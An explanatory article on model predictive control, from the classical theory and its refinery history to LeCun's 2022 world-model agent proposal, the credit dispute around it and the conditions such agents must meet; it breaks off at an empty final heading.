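# Model predictive control as the planning core of autonomous machine intelligence, and its use with learned world models

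## What is model predictive control?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method for steering a system by repeatedly planning a short way ahead. A computer uses a model of the system to simulate where different sequences of actions would lead, and finds the sequence whose predicted outcome best meets a set objective. It carries out only the first action (sometimes the first few), measures what happened, and plans again. Oil refineries began using MPC in the 1970s, and engineers now also run it on legged robots, drones and small racing cars. In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed the same loop, with a model learned from data, as the way an autonomous machine should reason and act. Several difficulties his proposal faces already appear in classical MPC, where the mathematics is simpler.

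### The loop and the problem inside it

The *state* is everything about the system at one moment that affects its future. For a cart on a rail, the state is position and velocity, because position alone doesn't determine where the cart will go next. A *world model* is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Control engineers usually call it "the model" or "the dynamics". Applying it repeatedly to a list of actions produces a *rollout*, a simulated future. The number of steps in the rollout is the *horizon*, $H$. The window of $H$ steps moves forward each time the computer replans, which is why engineers also call the method receding-horizon control.

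At every turn of the loop the computer observes the current state $x$ and solves one optimisation problem. In the standard form, as Grüne (2013) sets it out in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, with slightly different letters, the problem is

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_k, a_k) + F(x_H)$$

subject to

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, a_k), \qquad a_k \in A, \qquad x_k \in X, \qquad x_H \in X_f .$$

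Here $f$ is the world model and $a_k$ is the action at step $k$. The stage cost $\ell$ penalizes each step, typically for distance from a target and for effort. The terminal cost $F$ penalizes the state in which the rollout ends, to account for everything after the horizon. The sets $A$ and $X$ contain the allowed actions and states (a valve opens only so far, a reactor must stay below some temperature), and the terminal set $X_f$ restricts where the rollout may end. A plan that violates any of these constraints is rejected, however low its total cost. After finding the best sequence, the computer executes $a_0$, discards the rest and plans again from the next observation.

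The *value function* $V_H(x)$ is the lowest total cost obtainable from a state $x$ over horizon $H$. With an unlimited horizon it becomes $V_\infty(x)$, the cost of acting optimally forever. Reinforcement learning researchers usually maximise reward instead of minimising cost, which only changes the sign.

A *policy* is a function that returns an action for a state without search. The MPC loop also assigns an action to every state, but it has to solve an optimisation problem each time. For linear systems with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, engineers can sometimes compute the action for every state in advance and store it, as Keviczky (2006) notes in *Receding Horizon Control*, and the planner then becomes a policy.

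### A cart, worked by hand

Take a cart with position $p$ and velocity $v$. At each step the position grows by the velocity and the velocity grows by the chosen acceleration:

$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = v + a, \qquad a \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

The cart starts at rest at $p = 0$ and the target is $p = 2$. The cost is $(p-2)^2$ summed over the next three positions, with no terminal cost or terminal set.

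Three choices at three steps make 27 plans, few enough to check by hand. The first predicted position is 0 whatever the plan, because the cart is not yet moving. The second is $a_0$ and the third is $2a_0 + a_1$. The total is therefore

$$4 + (a_0 - 2)^2 + (2a_0 + a_1 - 2)^2,$$

and its minimum is 5, at $a_0 = 1$ and $a_1 = 0$. The third acceleration has dropped out: it changes the velocity too late to affect any position that counts. The computer executes the push of 1, observes the new state and repeats the calculation.

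| Time | Observed state (p, v) | Best plan | Predicted cost | Action executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1, 0, any | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0, −1, any | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | −1, 0, any | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 0, 0, any | 0 | 0 |

The executed actions are 1, 0, −1, and the cart comes to rest on the target. The first plan left the third action free, so it did not require that final brake. If the computer had set that action to 0 and run the whole plan without replanning, the cart would have reached $p = 2$ at velocity 1 and rolled past the target, even though the model was exact and nothing had disturbed the cart. Replanning added the brake because by time 1 the planning window had moved far enough to include the overshoot.

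If a gust of wind cancels the first push, the cart is still at (0, 0) at time 1. The remaining pushes in the original plan are 0 and 0, so following it would leave the cart at $p = 0$. A replanning controller observes (0, 0), solves the same problem as at the start, and pushes again, so the cart arrives one step late.

The horizon also matters. With $H = 1$, the cost depends only on the next position, $p + v$, which the acceleration doesn't affect. All three actions therefore have a cost of 4 at the start, so the computer has no basis for choosing a push. A push takes two steps to change the position, so a horizon of 2 is enough here and yields the same 1, 0, −1. In general, the horizon has to be at least as long as the delay between an action and its effect on the cost, unless something added at the end of the horizon accounts for later effects.

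Checking every plan quickly becomes impractical. This cart has about 3.5 billion possible action sequences over just twenty steps, and real actions are usually continuous, so practical planners search by sampling or by following gradients.

### Why the end of the horizon matters

The engineer wants good behaviour indefinitely, but the computer optimises only the next $H$ steps. This mismatch can make the controller unstable. Keviczky gives a linear system for which, even with a perfect model and no disturbances, the receding-horizon controller is unstable at a horizon of 2 and stable at a horizon of 3. Each plan is optimal for its own window, but the controller executes only the first action of each plan, and the resulting sequence of actions is not optimal for any particular objective. Nothing in the basic formula prevents those actions from driving the state away from the target.

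A second danger is that the controller can reach a state from which it can no longer satisfy its constraints. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes by Lee (2026), gives the example of a cart approaching a wall at 1 m/s with maximum braking of 2 m/s². Even at full braking it travels another 0.25 m, so once it is 0.15 m from the safety margin, no allowed action can keep it from crossing, however often the controller replans. A controller with a short horizon can get into this position while respecting every constraint at every step, because its earlier plans were too short to reach the wall. Control theorists call the missing property recursive feasibility, which means that if an admissible plan exists now, one will still exist after the controller executes the first action.

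The classical remedy is to design $F$ and $X_f$ so that both dangers disappear. It needs a simple backup controller $\kappa$ that works near the target, and two conditions on the terminal set. From any state in $X_f$, the backup controller must use only allowed actions and keep the system inside $X_f$. And one step under the backup controller must lower the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step:

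$$F\big(f(x, \kappa(x))\big) \le F(x) - \ell(x, \kappa(x)) \quad \text{for all } x \in X_f .$$

The proof is short. Suppose the computer has found an optimal plan that ends in $X_f$, and the system has executed its first action. Take the old plan, drop that first action, and append one action from the backup controller. This shifted plan is admissible, since it too ends in $X_f$, so a plan always exists at the next step. Its cost is the old cost, minus the stage cost just paid, plus whatever the extra step at the end adds, and the inequality ensures that the extra step adds nothing or less. The new optimum can only be as good as the shifted plan or better. Hence

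$$V_H(x_{\text{next}}) \le V_H(x) - \ell(x, a_0).$$

The value function falls at each step by at least the stage cost. It cannot fall below zero, so the stage costs must shrink towards zero, and if the stage cost is zero only at the target, the state converges there. A quantity that keeps falling in this way is called a Lyapunov function, the usual tool for proving stability. Grüne describes the survey by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), *Constrained model predictive control*, as probably the first work to develop the conditions for this proof systematically.

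The toy cart shows this pattern. Its predicted costs are 5, 1 and 0, and the two drops, 4 and 1, equal the stage costs it incurred. The cart also shows the effect of a terminal constraint, here that the rollout must end at rest on the target. From (0, 0) with $H = 3$, only the plan 1, 0, −1 satisfies the constraint, so the final braking action, which the first plan left open, is now required. With $H = 2$, no plan satisfies it because the cart cannot reach the target and stop in two steps, so the controller has no action to apply. Terminal constraints provide their guarantee but shrink the set of states from which the controller can start.

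A terminal cost is less strict. All actions tied for the one-step planner, but adding the terminal cost $F(p, v) = (p + v - 2)^2$ breaks the tie, and the planner produces 1, 0, −1 again. This cost penalises the cart's distance from position 2 one step after the horizon. A good terminal cost can thus replace part of the horizon. The ideal choice would be $V_\infty$, but Keviczky points out that anyone who already had that function would not need to optimise trajectories, so practical terminal costs are approximations. Learned critics, which estimate the cost that follows a state, can serve as $F$.

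Designing a terminal set and a backup controller for a complicated nonlinear system is hard. One alternative is to use a longer horizon. Without any terminal ingredients, the value function may fall by only a fraction $\alpha$ of the stage cost at each step, but any positive fraction still gives stability. Grüne shows that if the value function stays within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible stage cost, $\alpha$ is positive for long enough horizons and approaches 1 as they grow. The controller's total cost is then at most $V_\infty/\alpha$, so a long horizon also gives near-optimal performance.

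As a more recent alternative, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, multiply the stage costs in the last part of the horizon by a weight of at least $1/\alpha$. These weighted costs act as a terminal cost, without the need to construct a backup controller beforehand. Raising the weight enlarges the region of states with a stability guarantee. The proof still requires this last part to be long enough that the relaxed decrease holds near the target.

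These results all concern nominal MPC, which assumes that the model's errors are small enough to neglect. Robust MPC handles bounded disturbances by tightening the constraints, and stochastic MPC allows constraint violations up to a specified probability. Their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the assumed bound or distribution, and a model learned from video does not come with such a bound.

### How it differs from the linear-quadratic regulator

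The closest relative of MPC is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which grew out of Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. It applies when the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and there are no constraints. The infinite-horizon problem then has an exact solution, a fixed rule $a = -Kx$, where $x$ is the state. The engineer computes the matrix $K$ once by solving the algebraic Riccati equation, and the controller then only has to multiply the state by $-K$. In the terms above, LQR is a policy, because it does no search while the system runs.

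MPC trades the closed-form solution and the infinite horizon for the ability to handle constraints and nonlinear dynamics. For instance, the toy cart's pushes cannot exceed 1. A linear rule sets the push in proportion to the distance, so the push it computes at a distance of 200 is a hundred times the push at 2. An engineer can clip the command at the limit, but the rule was computed without accounting for that limit, so the cart may start braking too late.

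LQR can also be used within MPC. The Riccati equation gives the exact cost-to-go of the unconstrained linear problem, and Keviczky presents this as the usual terminal cost for linear MPC, with the LQR rule as the backup controller. If no constraint is active, such a controller picks the same action as LQR at any horizon, so planning is useful only when a constraint is active.

Controllers in the process industries nearly always have to handle constraints. Qin and Badgwell (2003) explain in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* that the most profitable operating point of a refinery unit often lies where several limits meet, so a controller has to hold the process close to its limits without crossing them. They list constraints, nonlinear processes and uncertain models among the reasons why the extension of LQR to noisy measurements had so little effect on these industries.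 But they suspect the largest reason was cultural, because plant engineers at the time either had never encountered the theory or thought it impractical.

### From flight paths to refineries

The trajectory optimisation used in model predictive control predates the control method itself. Around 1960 the American engineers Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson separately developed gradient methods for optimising a trajectory. Their methods simulate the trajectory under a trial sequence of controls, carry the derivatives of the cost backward through the dynamics from the last step to the first, adjust the whole sequence in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeat. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, performs the same backward calculation.

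The Soviet researcher A. I. Propoi described a moving-horizon controller in 1963, and a 1967 textbook on optimal control by E. B. Lee and L. Markus set out the procedure of measuring, computing a control sequence very rapidly, using its first portion and repeating. Computers were too slow for the idea to have much effect. It became practical in chemical plants, which change slowly enough that a controller has minutes or even hours between updates to run each optimisation.

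Two industrial groups developed model predictive control independently. Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, outlined his version in a 1969 doctoral proposal to the University of Houston and tested it in 1973, when a strike kept him locked inside a New Orleans refinery for three or four months. As process manager of the catalytic cracking department, he could run the test without anyone's permission. Skogestad and Adams (2025), who publish his proposal and letters in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, treat the resulting method as the genesis of MPC. In France, Richalet, Rault and colleagues (1978) reported in *Model Predictive Heuristic Control* that their version had run on a dozen large industrial processes for more than a year. Propoi had described the idea on paper before either group, but they made the loop work on running plants.

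The French system's internal model represented each output as a weighted sum of past inputs, commonly with 40 weights for each input-output pair. The engineers fitted those weights to test data from the plant instead of deriving them from chemistry. The computer searched for future inputs that would bring the predicted output close to a desired path, usually over about ten points. As in model predictive control today, it applied only the first input and repeated the search at the next sample. Richalet and colleagues recognized that too large a mismatch between model and plant could make the controller unstable.

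MPC made money because its steadier control let operators move a setpoint closer to a constraint without crossing it. Qin and Badgwell cite reported gains of $150,000 a year on one refinery column. Shell's engineers wrote the constraints explicitly into the optimisation in 1983, and by the end of 1999 industry had at least 4,500 MPC installations, most of them in refineries and petrochemical plants. Faster computers and solvers then made the method practical for moving machines. Lee's examples include the four-legged MIT Cheetah 3, which plans the forces its feet exert on the ground, and a food-cutting robot from 2015, which used a learned model because its engineers could not easily write down the physics of a knife cutting food.

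## How did LeCun's 2022 proposal put this loop at the centre of an autonomous agent?

In a refinery, engineers decide which measurements make up the state, fit a model to that one plant and write the cost function themselves. Yann LeCun wanted an agent that could do most of that work on its own. In June 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, he posted a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, on OpenReview, a site where researchers comment publicly on manuscripts. LeCun (2022) asked how an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours, when self-driving systems fell short of human reliability even after huge amounts of expert data and millions of simulated trials. He suggested that the answer lies in world models, which people and animals build largely by watching and use to predict what an action would do before they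 try it. A learner driver, for example, can predict that taking a bend too fast will send the car off the road without having to try it.

LeCun proposed combining mostly familiar parts into one agent that uses MPC to choose its actions. He reported no experiments and admitted that he did not know how to build some of the parts.

### The six modules

| Module | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Perception | An estimate of the current state of the world, from sensor readings |
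| World model | The states that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions, and any parts of the current state that the sensors missed |
| Cost | One number, the *energy*, for how bad a state is for the agent |
| Actor | Proposed action sequences, improved until their predicted cost is low |
| Short-term memory | A store of past, current and predicted states with their costs |
| Configurator | Adjustments to the other five modules for the task at hand |

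The perception module is an encoder that turns an observation $x$, such as a camera image, into a latent state $s = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$. (Control engineers use $x$ for the state itself.) The world model is a predictor that works entirely on latent states, so it doesn't have to generate the future image. In a September 2022 interview, ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, LeCun explained that a self-driving car needs to predict what other cars, cyclists and a child chasing a ball will do, but not how leaves will move in the wind or how ripples will cross a pond behind the trees. A model that has to produce every pixel wastes capacity on those details. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns to predict the latent representation of a target and can leave them out. Where several futures are possible, an extra latent variable selects among them.

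Every module is differentiable, including the learned world model that stands in for the real world, so the agent can calculate how a small change in any module's output would change the final cost. It can't do this calculation through the real world. After a robot pushes a cup, its camera image doesn't show how much better a slightly softer push would have worked. To find out, the robot would have to push again many times, with small variations. LeCun calls this slow and potentially dangerous, and identifies it with the policy-gradient methods of reinforcement learning.

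The toy cart, which starts at rest at position 0 with a target at 2, shows how those derivatives improve a plan. Suppose its acceleration can now take any value from −1 to 1, and the first plan is not to push at all. The cart stays at 0 for all three predicted positions, for a cost of 12. The derivative of the cost is −12 with respect to the first push, −4 with respect to the second and 0 with respect to the third. Pushing harder at once therefore lowers the cost three times as fast as pushing harder one step later. Moving the plan against this gradient with a step size of 0.05 gives pushes of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and lowers the predicted cost to 6.32. The cart's derivatives are simple enough to find by hand. In LeCun's agent, backpropagation would compute them through the cost and every repeated application of the predictor.

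### An episode of planning

LeCun calls planning through the world model *Mode-2*. One episode has seven steps.

1. **Perception.** The encoder computes the current latent state $s[0]$, and the cost module stores its cost.
2. **Action proposal.** The actor puts forward an initial sequence of actions $a[0], \dots, a[T]$.
3. **Simulation.** The world model produces a rollout, using $s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$.
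4. **Evaluation.** The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states.
5. **Planning.** The actor changes the sequence to lower that total, for instance by following the gradient. Steps 2 to 5 may have to repeat many times.
6. **Acting.** The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The whole process then begins again from the next observation.
7. **Memory.** The agent stores the states and their costs, as training data for the critic.

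The total in step 4 is

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t]).$$

This $F$ is the cost of the whole rollout, although control engineers often use the same letter for the terminal cost. It excludes the cost of the current state $s[0]$, since no action can change that state.

LeCun states that this procedure is essentially MPC with a receding horizon, except that his agent learns both the world model and the cost function. The cost function is only partly learned, however, because one component of it never changes. Unlike the classical problem, LeCun's formula has no hard constraints. Overheating a motor, for example, adds to the same sum as every other cost, so a large enough reduction elsewhere can outweigh it. He also specifies no terminal set or backup controller, so the classical proof that the system settles at its target does not carry over.

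### The intrinsic cost and the critic

The cost of a state has two components:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), \qquad IC(s) = \sum_{i} u_i\, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j} v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

$IC$ is the *intrinsic cost*, which the designer builds in and learning does not change. Its terms $IC_i$ are the agent's basic drives. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force on a limb, dangerous heat and a low battery. A walking robot might have a term that falls when it stands up, and a robot that works with people might have one that rises when a person nearby is in pain. A curiosity term could send the agent into situations that its world model predicts badly. $TC$ is the *trainable cost*, or critic, which estimates future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so the agent can focus on different things at different times.

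LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to prevent the agent's behaviour from collapsing or drifting towards something bad. But the configurator may change the weights of the cost's terms, and a drive with a weight of zero has no effect. LeCun recommends keeping this adjustment simple and leaving most of the flexibility to the critic. He warns that a more elaborate adjustment could make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails.

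The critic trains on the agent's memory. Each time the intrinsic cost module scores a state, it stores three things: the time $\tau$, the state $s_\tau$ and the cost $IC(s_\tau)$. For training, the critic retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost recorded some time $\delta$ later, and adjusts its parameters to reduce

$$\big\| IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \big\|^2 .$$

Suppose a delivery robot runs out of power at minute 50, far from its charger. At minute 40 its intrinsic cost was still low. With $\delta$ equal to ten minutes, the critic trains on the state at minute 40 paired with the intrinsic cost at minute 50, and learns to give a high cost to states like the one at minute 40. A planner that simulates only a few seconds ahead will then avoid driving far from the charger on a half-empty battery, although the consequences lie far beyond its horizon. The stored states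 may also come from imagined rollouts, which provide more training data but can pass errors in the world model on to the critic.

In this simplest form the critic predicts the cost at one later moment, whereas the value function of control theory adds up all future costs. LeCun mentions that more complex schemes could predict discounted sums or whole distributions. His formula adds the critic's estimate at every step of the rollout, so it can count the same cost twice. With a horizon of 10 and a $\delta$ of 3, the intrinsic cost at step 8 enters once directly and again through the critic's estimate at step 5. Classical MPC avoids this by adding its terminal cost only once, at the final state. LeCun doesn't discuss the double counting, but he gives the formula as a sketch, so it probably shouldn't be read too literally.

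LeCun argues for specifying behaviour through a cost, rather than programming each response directly or training the agent to copy an expert. An objective is much simpler to write down than a complete behaviour, he says, and it lets the agent handle unexpected situations better. If a chair blocks the usual route, a planner can look for another one, while a preset routine may fail. He also thinks that agents of this kind will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. The intrinsic cost would correspond to immediate feelings such as pain or hunger, and the critic's predictions to fear and elation. He labels his comparisons with the brain as somewhat speculative, and the planning method does not depend on them.

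### From planning to habit

In *Mode-1* the agent acts without planning. The encoder computes the state, and a policy maps it directly to an action, $a[0] = A(s[0])$. The agent doesn't use the world model or the cost to choose the action, but it can still predict the next state and use the prediction error to correct its world model. LeCun named the two modes by analogy with psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 (fast, automatic thinking) and System 2 (slow, deliberate thinking).

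Mode-2 is expensive because each decision requires many passes through the world model. The agent also has only one world model, which the configurator sets up for one task at a time. A policy needs a single pass, and the agent can run several policies at once. So LeCun proposes to turn plans into policies. The agent first plans in Mode-2 and obtains an optimised sequence $\check a[0], \dots, \check a[T]$. It then adjusts the policy to reduce a divergence

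$$D\big(\check a[t],\, A(s[t])\big)$$

between the action the planner found and the action the policy returns in the same state. This is amortisation: the agent pays for the search during training and afterwards gets an approximate answer almost for free.

For some linear systems, engineers can compute an exact controller in advance and store it. A neural network policy can cover far larger problems, but only approximately, and it will be least reliable in states unlike those the planner has already dealt with. LeCun also gives the policy a second use that depends less on its accuracy. It can supply the first proposal in step 2 of a Mode-2 episode, so the planner only has to improve a reasonable plan instead of starting from nothing.

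### Planning as a form of reasoning

LeCun makes the broader claim that Mode-2 is a kind of reasoning, perhaps the most common kind in natural intelligence. He uses "reasoning" to mean any search for values that satisfy a set of constraints or minimise an energy. His example in the ZDNET interview is Kelley and Bryson's gradient method, applied to a rocket bound for a space station. The method changes the commands but not the model of the rocket, so LeCun calls the process inference rather than learning. Solving a sudoku is also reasoning in this sense, with the missing digits as the unknowns and the number of broken rules as the energy.

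The claim is hard to refute when put that broadly, because almost any problem with a checkable answer can be written as a minimisation. In substance, it is a requirement that the agent be designed to search, when it makes a decision, over quantities that no network outputs directly. A network that maps an input straight to an output does not search in this way and uses a fixed amount of computation. LeCun leaves open whether such a search can account for all human and animal reasoning.

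He also used the argument against large language models, which in 2022 he considered capable of only very limited reasoning. His own later material shows that this judgement has not held up. In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) credits AI systems with proving theorems and winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, but says that agents running on language models do no reasoning at all. Proving theorems is reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word. His remaining contrast concerns the physical world, where he asks why such systems still cannot clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours.

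### The configurator, and what LeCun left open

In LeCun's design, the configurator decides which cost the planner should minimise at any given moment. To assemble a machine, for example, it might set up the critic to measure whether a nut is on its screw, let the planner work until it is, and then move on to the next part. The configurator also adapts the world model to the task. If the world model is a transformer (the type of network behind language models), the configurator can do this by giving it a few extra inputs. LeCun expects one adaptable model to use data and hardware better than a separate model for each skill, because what the agent learns about gravity while stacking boxes also applies when it pours water.

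LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal. He does not specify how it would break a complex task into a sequence of subgoals, or how it would learn to. This is a serious gap for an agent that he calls autonomous, because until it is filled, a person has to supply the subgoals and the agent decides only how to get from one to the next. A two-level version of the planner, in which the upper level sets targets for the lower one, partly addresses this gap.

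He also leaves open which search method to use for step 5, and concedes that the optimisation may be very difficult in practice even though every module has a gradient. He calls the short-term memory "fuzzy". He compared the project to getting to the moon, saying that the field had built a ladder but needed a rocket, and that he could give the principles of the rocket but not the details.

### Who had the idea first

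LeCun opens by saying that other authors had already formulated almost all of his ideas, and that he claims priority for none of them. Towards the end he names four things as perhaps his main original contributions: the overall architecture of differentiable modules, the hierarchical version of JEPA, a family of methods for training it, and a way to use it for hierarchical planning under uncertainty. He does not list the planning loop, and he told ZDNET that planning by minimising a cost is classical optimal control and that he claimed no novelty for it.

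The earliest work LeCun credits is that of the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. For control theory, LeCun cites Kelley and Bryson. He traces MPC to the 1950s, which treats their trajectory optimisation and the later practice of replanning as one method. For learned models, he cites Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart (1992), who trained a controller by sending errors back through a neural network that had learned to predict the results of actions. He also cites Richard Sutton's reinforcement learning architecture Dyna (1991) as an early case of using a predictive model to choose actions.

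Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who had published on neural world models since 1990, thought the list left out the most important work, much of it his own. In July 2022 he posted a critique on OpenReview and a blog post. He argued in replies printed alongside LeCun's ZDNET interview that LeCun could not disclaim priority and also list main original contributions, when several papers from the 1990s and later already contained most of them.

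Schmidhuber's more specific claims concern two early systems, both described in DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument*. A technical report from February 1990 paired a controller network with a second network that predicted the world, and the controller planned by running "mental experiments" in the predictor. Schmidhuber says it was the first paper to call such a predictor a world model. In 1992 he and Daniel Prelinger described what he now calls Predictability Maximization. Two networks receive different inputs, such as the two views in a stereo image. Training pulls their outputs together, while a further term keeps the outputs for different scenes apart so that the networks don't always give the same answer. Schmidhuber considers JEPA essentially identical to this method.

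LeCun answered in 2022 that neither he nor Schmidhuber had invented these things. He wrote that differentiable world models came from optimal control, and that several researchers had used neural networks to learn them in the late 1980s, before Schmidhuber. After the Brown lecture in April 2026 revived the quarrel, he repeated this on LinkedIn and added that ideas are "a dime a dozen" and that making them work is what matters. In a mocking post, which Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces, he wrote that as a schoolboy he had written down f(x) = 0, that every theory is a special case of it, and that he had therefore invented everything.

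LeCun has the stronger case on the planning loop, because control engineers were running it in factories well before 1990 and he never claimed it as his own. Schmidhuber has a point about JEPA. The 1992 system relies on the same balance between outputs that agree and outputs that stay informative, and DeSegur finds that neither LeCun's paper nor the main JEPA papers that followed cite it. The older system was small and did not grow into a controller for an agent, but that is a difference in what people built with the idea. LeCun's own standard is that credit belongs to those who make an idea work. By that standard, his 2022 paper earns little credit until somebody builds the agent, because it contains no experiments.

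### From a position paper to a company

A year later, Meta announced *I-JEPA* (2023), the first model it presented as a product of this vision. The network learned from images by comparing abstract representations instead of pixels. It took no actions, so it tested LeCun's ideas about training but not the planning loop. In lecture slides from January 2024, LeCun (2024) used a new name for the whole design, "Objective-Driven AI Architecture", which refers to how the system produces its output by searching for actions that accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails.

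LeCun's April 2026 lecture at Brown is the fullest recent restatement of the proposal. Its planning diagrams leave out the 2022 paper's drives, such as hunger and pain. A task cost applies to the final predicted state, and guardrail costs restrict the states on the way there. This is closer to a machine given a job by its user than to an artificial animal with its own needs. The loop has not changed, and LeCun still refers his audience to the 2022 paper. He now recommends the loop more strongly, advising researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of MPC except for correcting the world model or the critic when a plan goes wrong. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told the audience that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might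 be dangerous.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after roughly twelve years, and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he could try the proposal, with himself as executive chairman. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned a Paris headquarters and was in talks that would value it at about $3.5 billion before its launch. It later raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His co-founder, Alexandre LeBrun, earlier founded Wit.ai, which Facebook bought in 2015.

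The company's aims resemble those of the 2022 paper, but with customers in mind. LeCun lists agents that have persistent memory, plan complex actions hierarchically, accomplish new tasks without prior training, and remain controllable and safe. Many of his intended applications are industrial. For example, a modern turbofan engine has more than a thousand sensors, and he wants to learn a model from such data that predicts the effects of intervening on the engine. Shell's engineers did something similar for a catalytic cracker in the 1970s, but they chose the variables and ran the tests on the plant themselves.

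LeCun said at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called large language models a dead end at the RAISE summit in July 2026, where he again argued for world models. According to his Brown slides, AMI Labs' agents work by planning with a world model, but the company has disclosed little about what it will sell. Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, told a conference panel in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

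## What must be true for such an agent to work?

Such an agent acts well only if seven conditions all hold. Classical MPC depends on the same conditions but meets most of them in other ways.

| Condition | How classical MPC meets it | What LeCun's paper leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The latent state holds what matters | Engineers choose the state variables and measure or estimate them | Whether training on video yields the right abstractions, and how memory keeps track of things out of view |
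| Predictions hold for the actions the planner tries | The model comes from physics or from tests on the plant | How much the agent can learn by watching and how much only by acting |
| The cost ranks outcomes correctly | Engineers write it in measured quantities | Absent from his list of gaps |
| The search finds a good plan | A linear model and a quadratic cost leave no poor local minima | Which search to use; he warns that the problem may be very difficult |
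| The horizon or the critic covers what matters | A terminal cost and terminal set, or a long enough horizon | Absent from his list of gaps |
| Planning fits the time available | Slow plants or fast solvers | He calls planning "onerous" but gives no timings |
| Something sets the right subgoals | An operator sets the target | How the configurator would find them |

### What fails with each condition

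A single camera image shows the toy cart's position but not its velocity. At position 1, with the target at 2, a cart moving at velocity 1 has to brake, while a cart at rest has to push. An encoder that sees only one image gives both carts the same latent state, so the planner chooses the same action for both, which is wrong for one of them. A better predictor or a longer search can't fix this, because the latent state doesn't contain the velocity. Encoding two consecutive images would fix this case. In general, a latent state is sufficient if knowing the agent's full history wouldn't improve the predictions made from it. Huang (2026) points out in *VJEPA* that planners built on joint-embedding models assume their latent states are sufficient without any formal guarantee.

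JEPA training makes the assumption riskier because it encourages the encoder to drop whatever is hard to predict. Dropping the movement of leaves in the wind is harmless, but the encoder may also drop a child between parked cars, who is hard to predict too. LeCun suggests training extra outputs to predict variables known to be relevant, but then engineers again have to do some of the work of choosing what the state includes.

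The condition on predictions is hard to meet because the predictor learns from recorded actions, while the planner can score any action. Recordings of careful driving, for example, contain no hard swerves at speed. If the model wrongly predicts that a swerve ends well, the planner will choose it because of that error. This is called model exploitation. An equation from physics can still be right outside the range of the data used to test it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 papers in *From Generation to Simulation* and concluded that generative world models learn the patterns in their training data rather than invariant physical laws, so their predictions may not hold outside that data.

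Even a competent planner will pursue the wrong outcome if its cost function is wrong. In a refinery, the cost function uses temperatures and flows that engineers can measure directly. LeCun's intrinsic cost is fixed, but its input is a latent state whose meaning depends on training. For example, a fixed rule about battery charge works only while the same part of the latent state encodes battery charge. Few learned models give designers more readable variables. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 implementations let a user query the states of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. Many planners instead use the distance to a goal image in latent space as the cost, which may also rank outcomes wrongly.

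The search can fail even when the model and the cost are right. Suppose a robot's first plan heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle. By symmetry, moving the path slightly left is as good as moving it slightly right, so the gradient has no sideways component. Gradient descent may then only shorten the plan until the robot stops in front of the obstacle. Classical MPC tolerates some imperfection in the search because its stability proof requires only that the new plan be at least as good as the old one shifted by a step, but LeCun's agent has no such proof.

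If the horizon is too short and the critic is poor, the planner has no basis for preferring one action to another. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, measured this on recorded movements of a simulated robot arm. They tested a grid of 441 possible first actions and counted how many had a lower predicted cost than the recorded one. With a predictor trained to look half a second ahead, the share was 0.4% for goals half a second away, 41% at one second and 53% at two seconds, which is about chance. With a predictor trained to look two seconds ahead, the share stayed below 2% at all three distances.

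Planning time limits which tasks such an agent can do. Hu and colleagues timed DINO-WM, a planner that predicts in the latent space of a pretrained image encoder, on a simulated block-pushing task. Fifty trials, each with three rounds of planning, took 7.7 hours on one graphics card, or about three minutes a round. Their own faster method needed 1.2 seconds per plan on a real robot arm. That may be fast enough for moving a cup, but a car at 50 km/h covers almost 17 metres in that time.

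Finally, even if all of this works, the agent can still fail if its subgoal is wrong. For example, a robot that has to fetch a cup from a closed cupboard needs to open the door first. If its configurator sets "hand at the cup" as the next target, the planner will move the hand as close to the cup as it can without opening the door.

These conditions also trade off against one another. A stronger search is better at finding plans that exploit the model's mistakes. A longer horizon covers more consequences but relies on predictions further from anything the agent has observed.

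### How errors grow along a rollout

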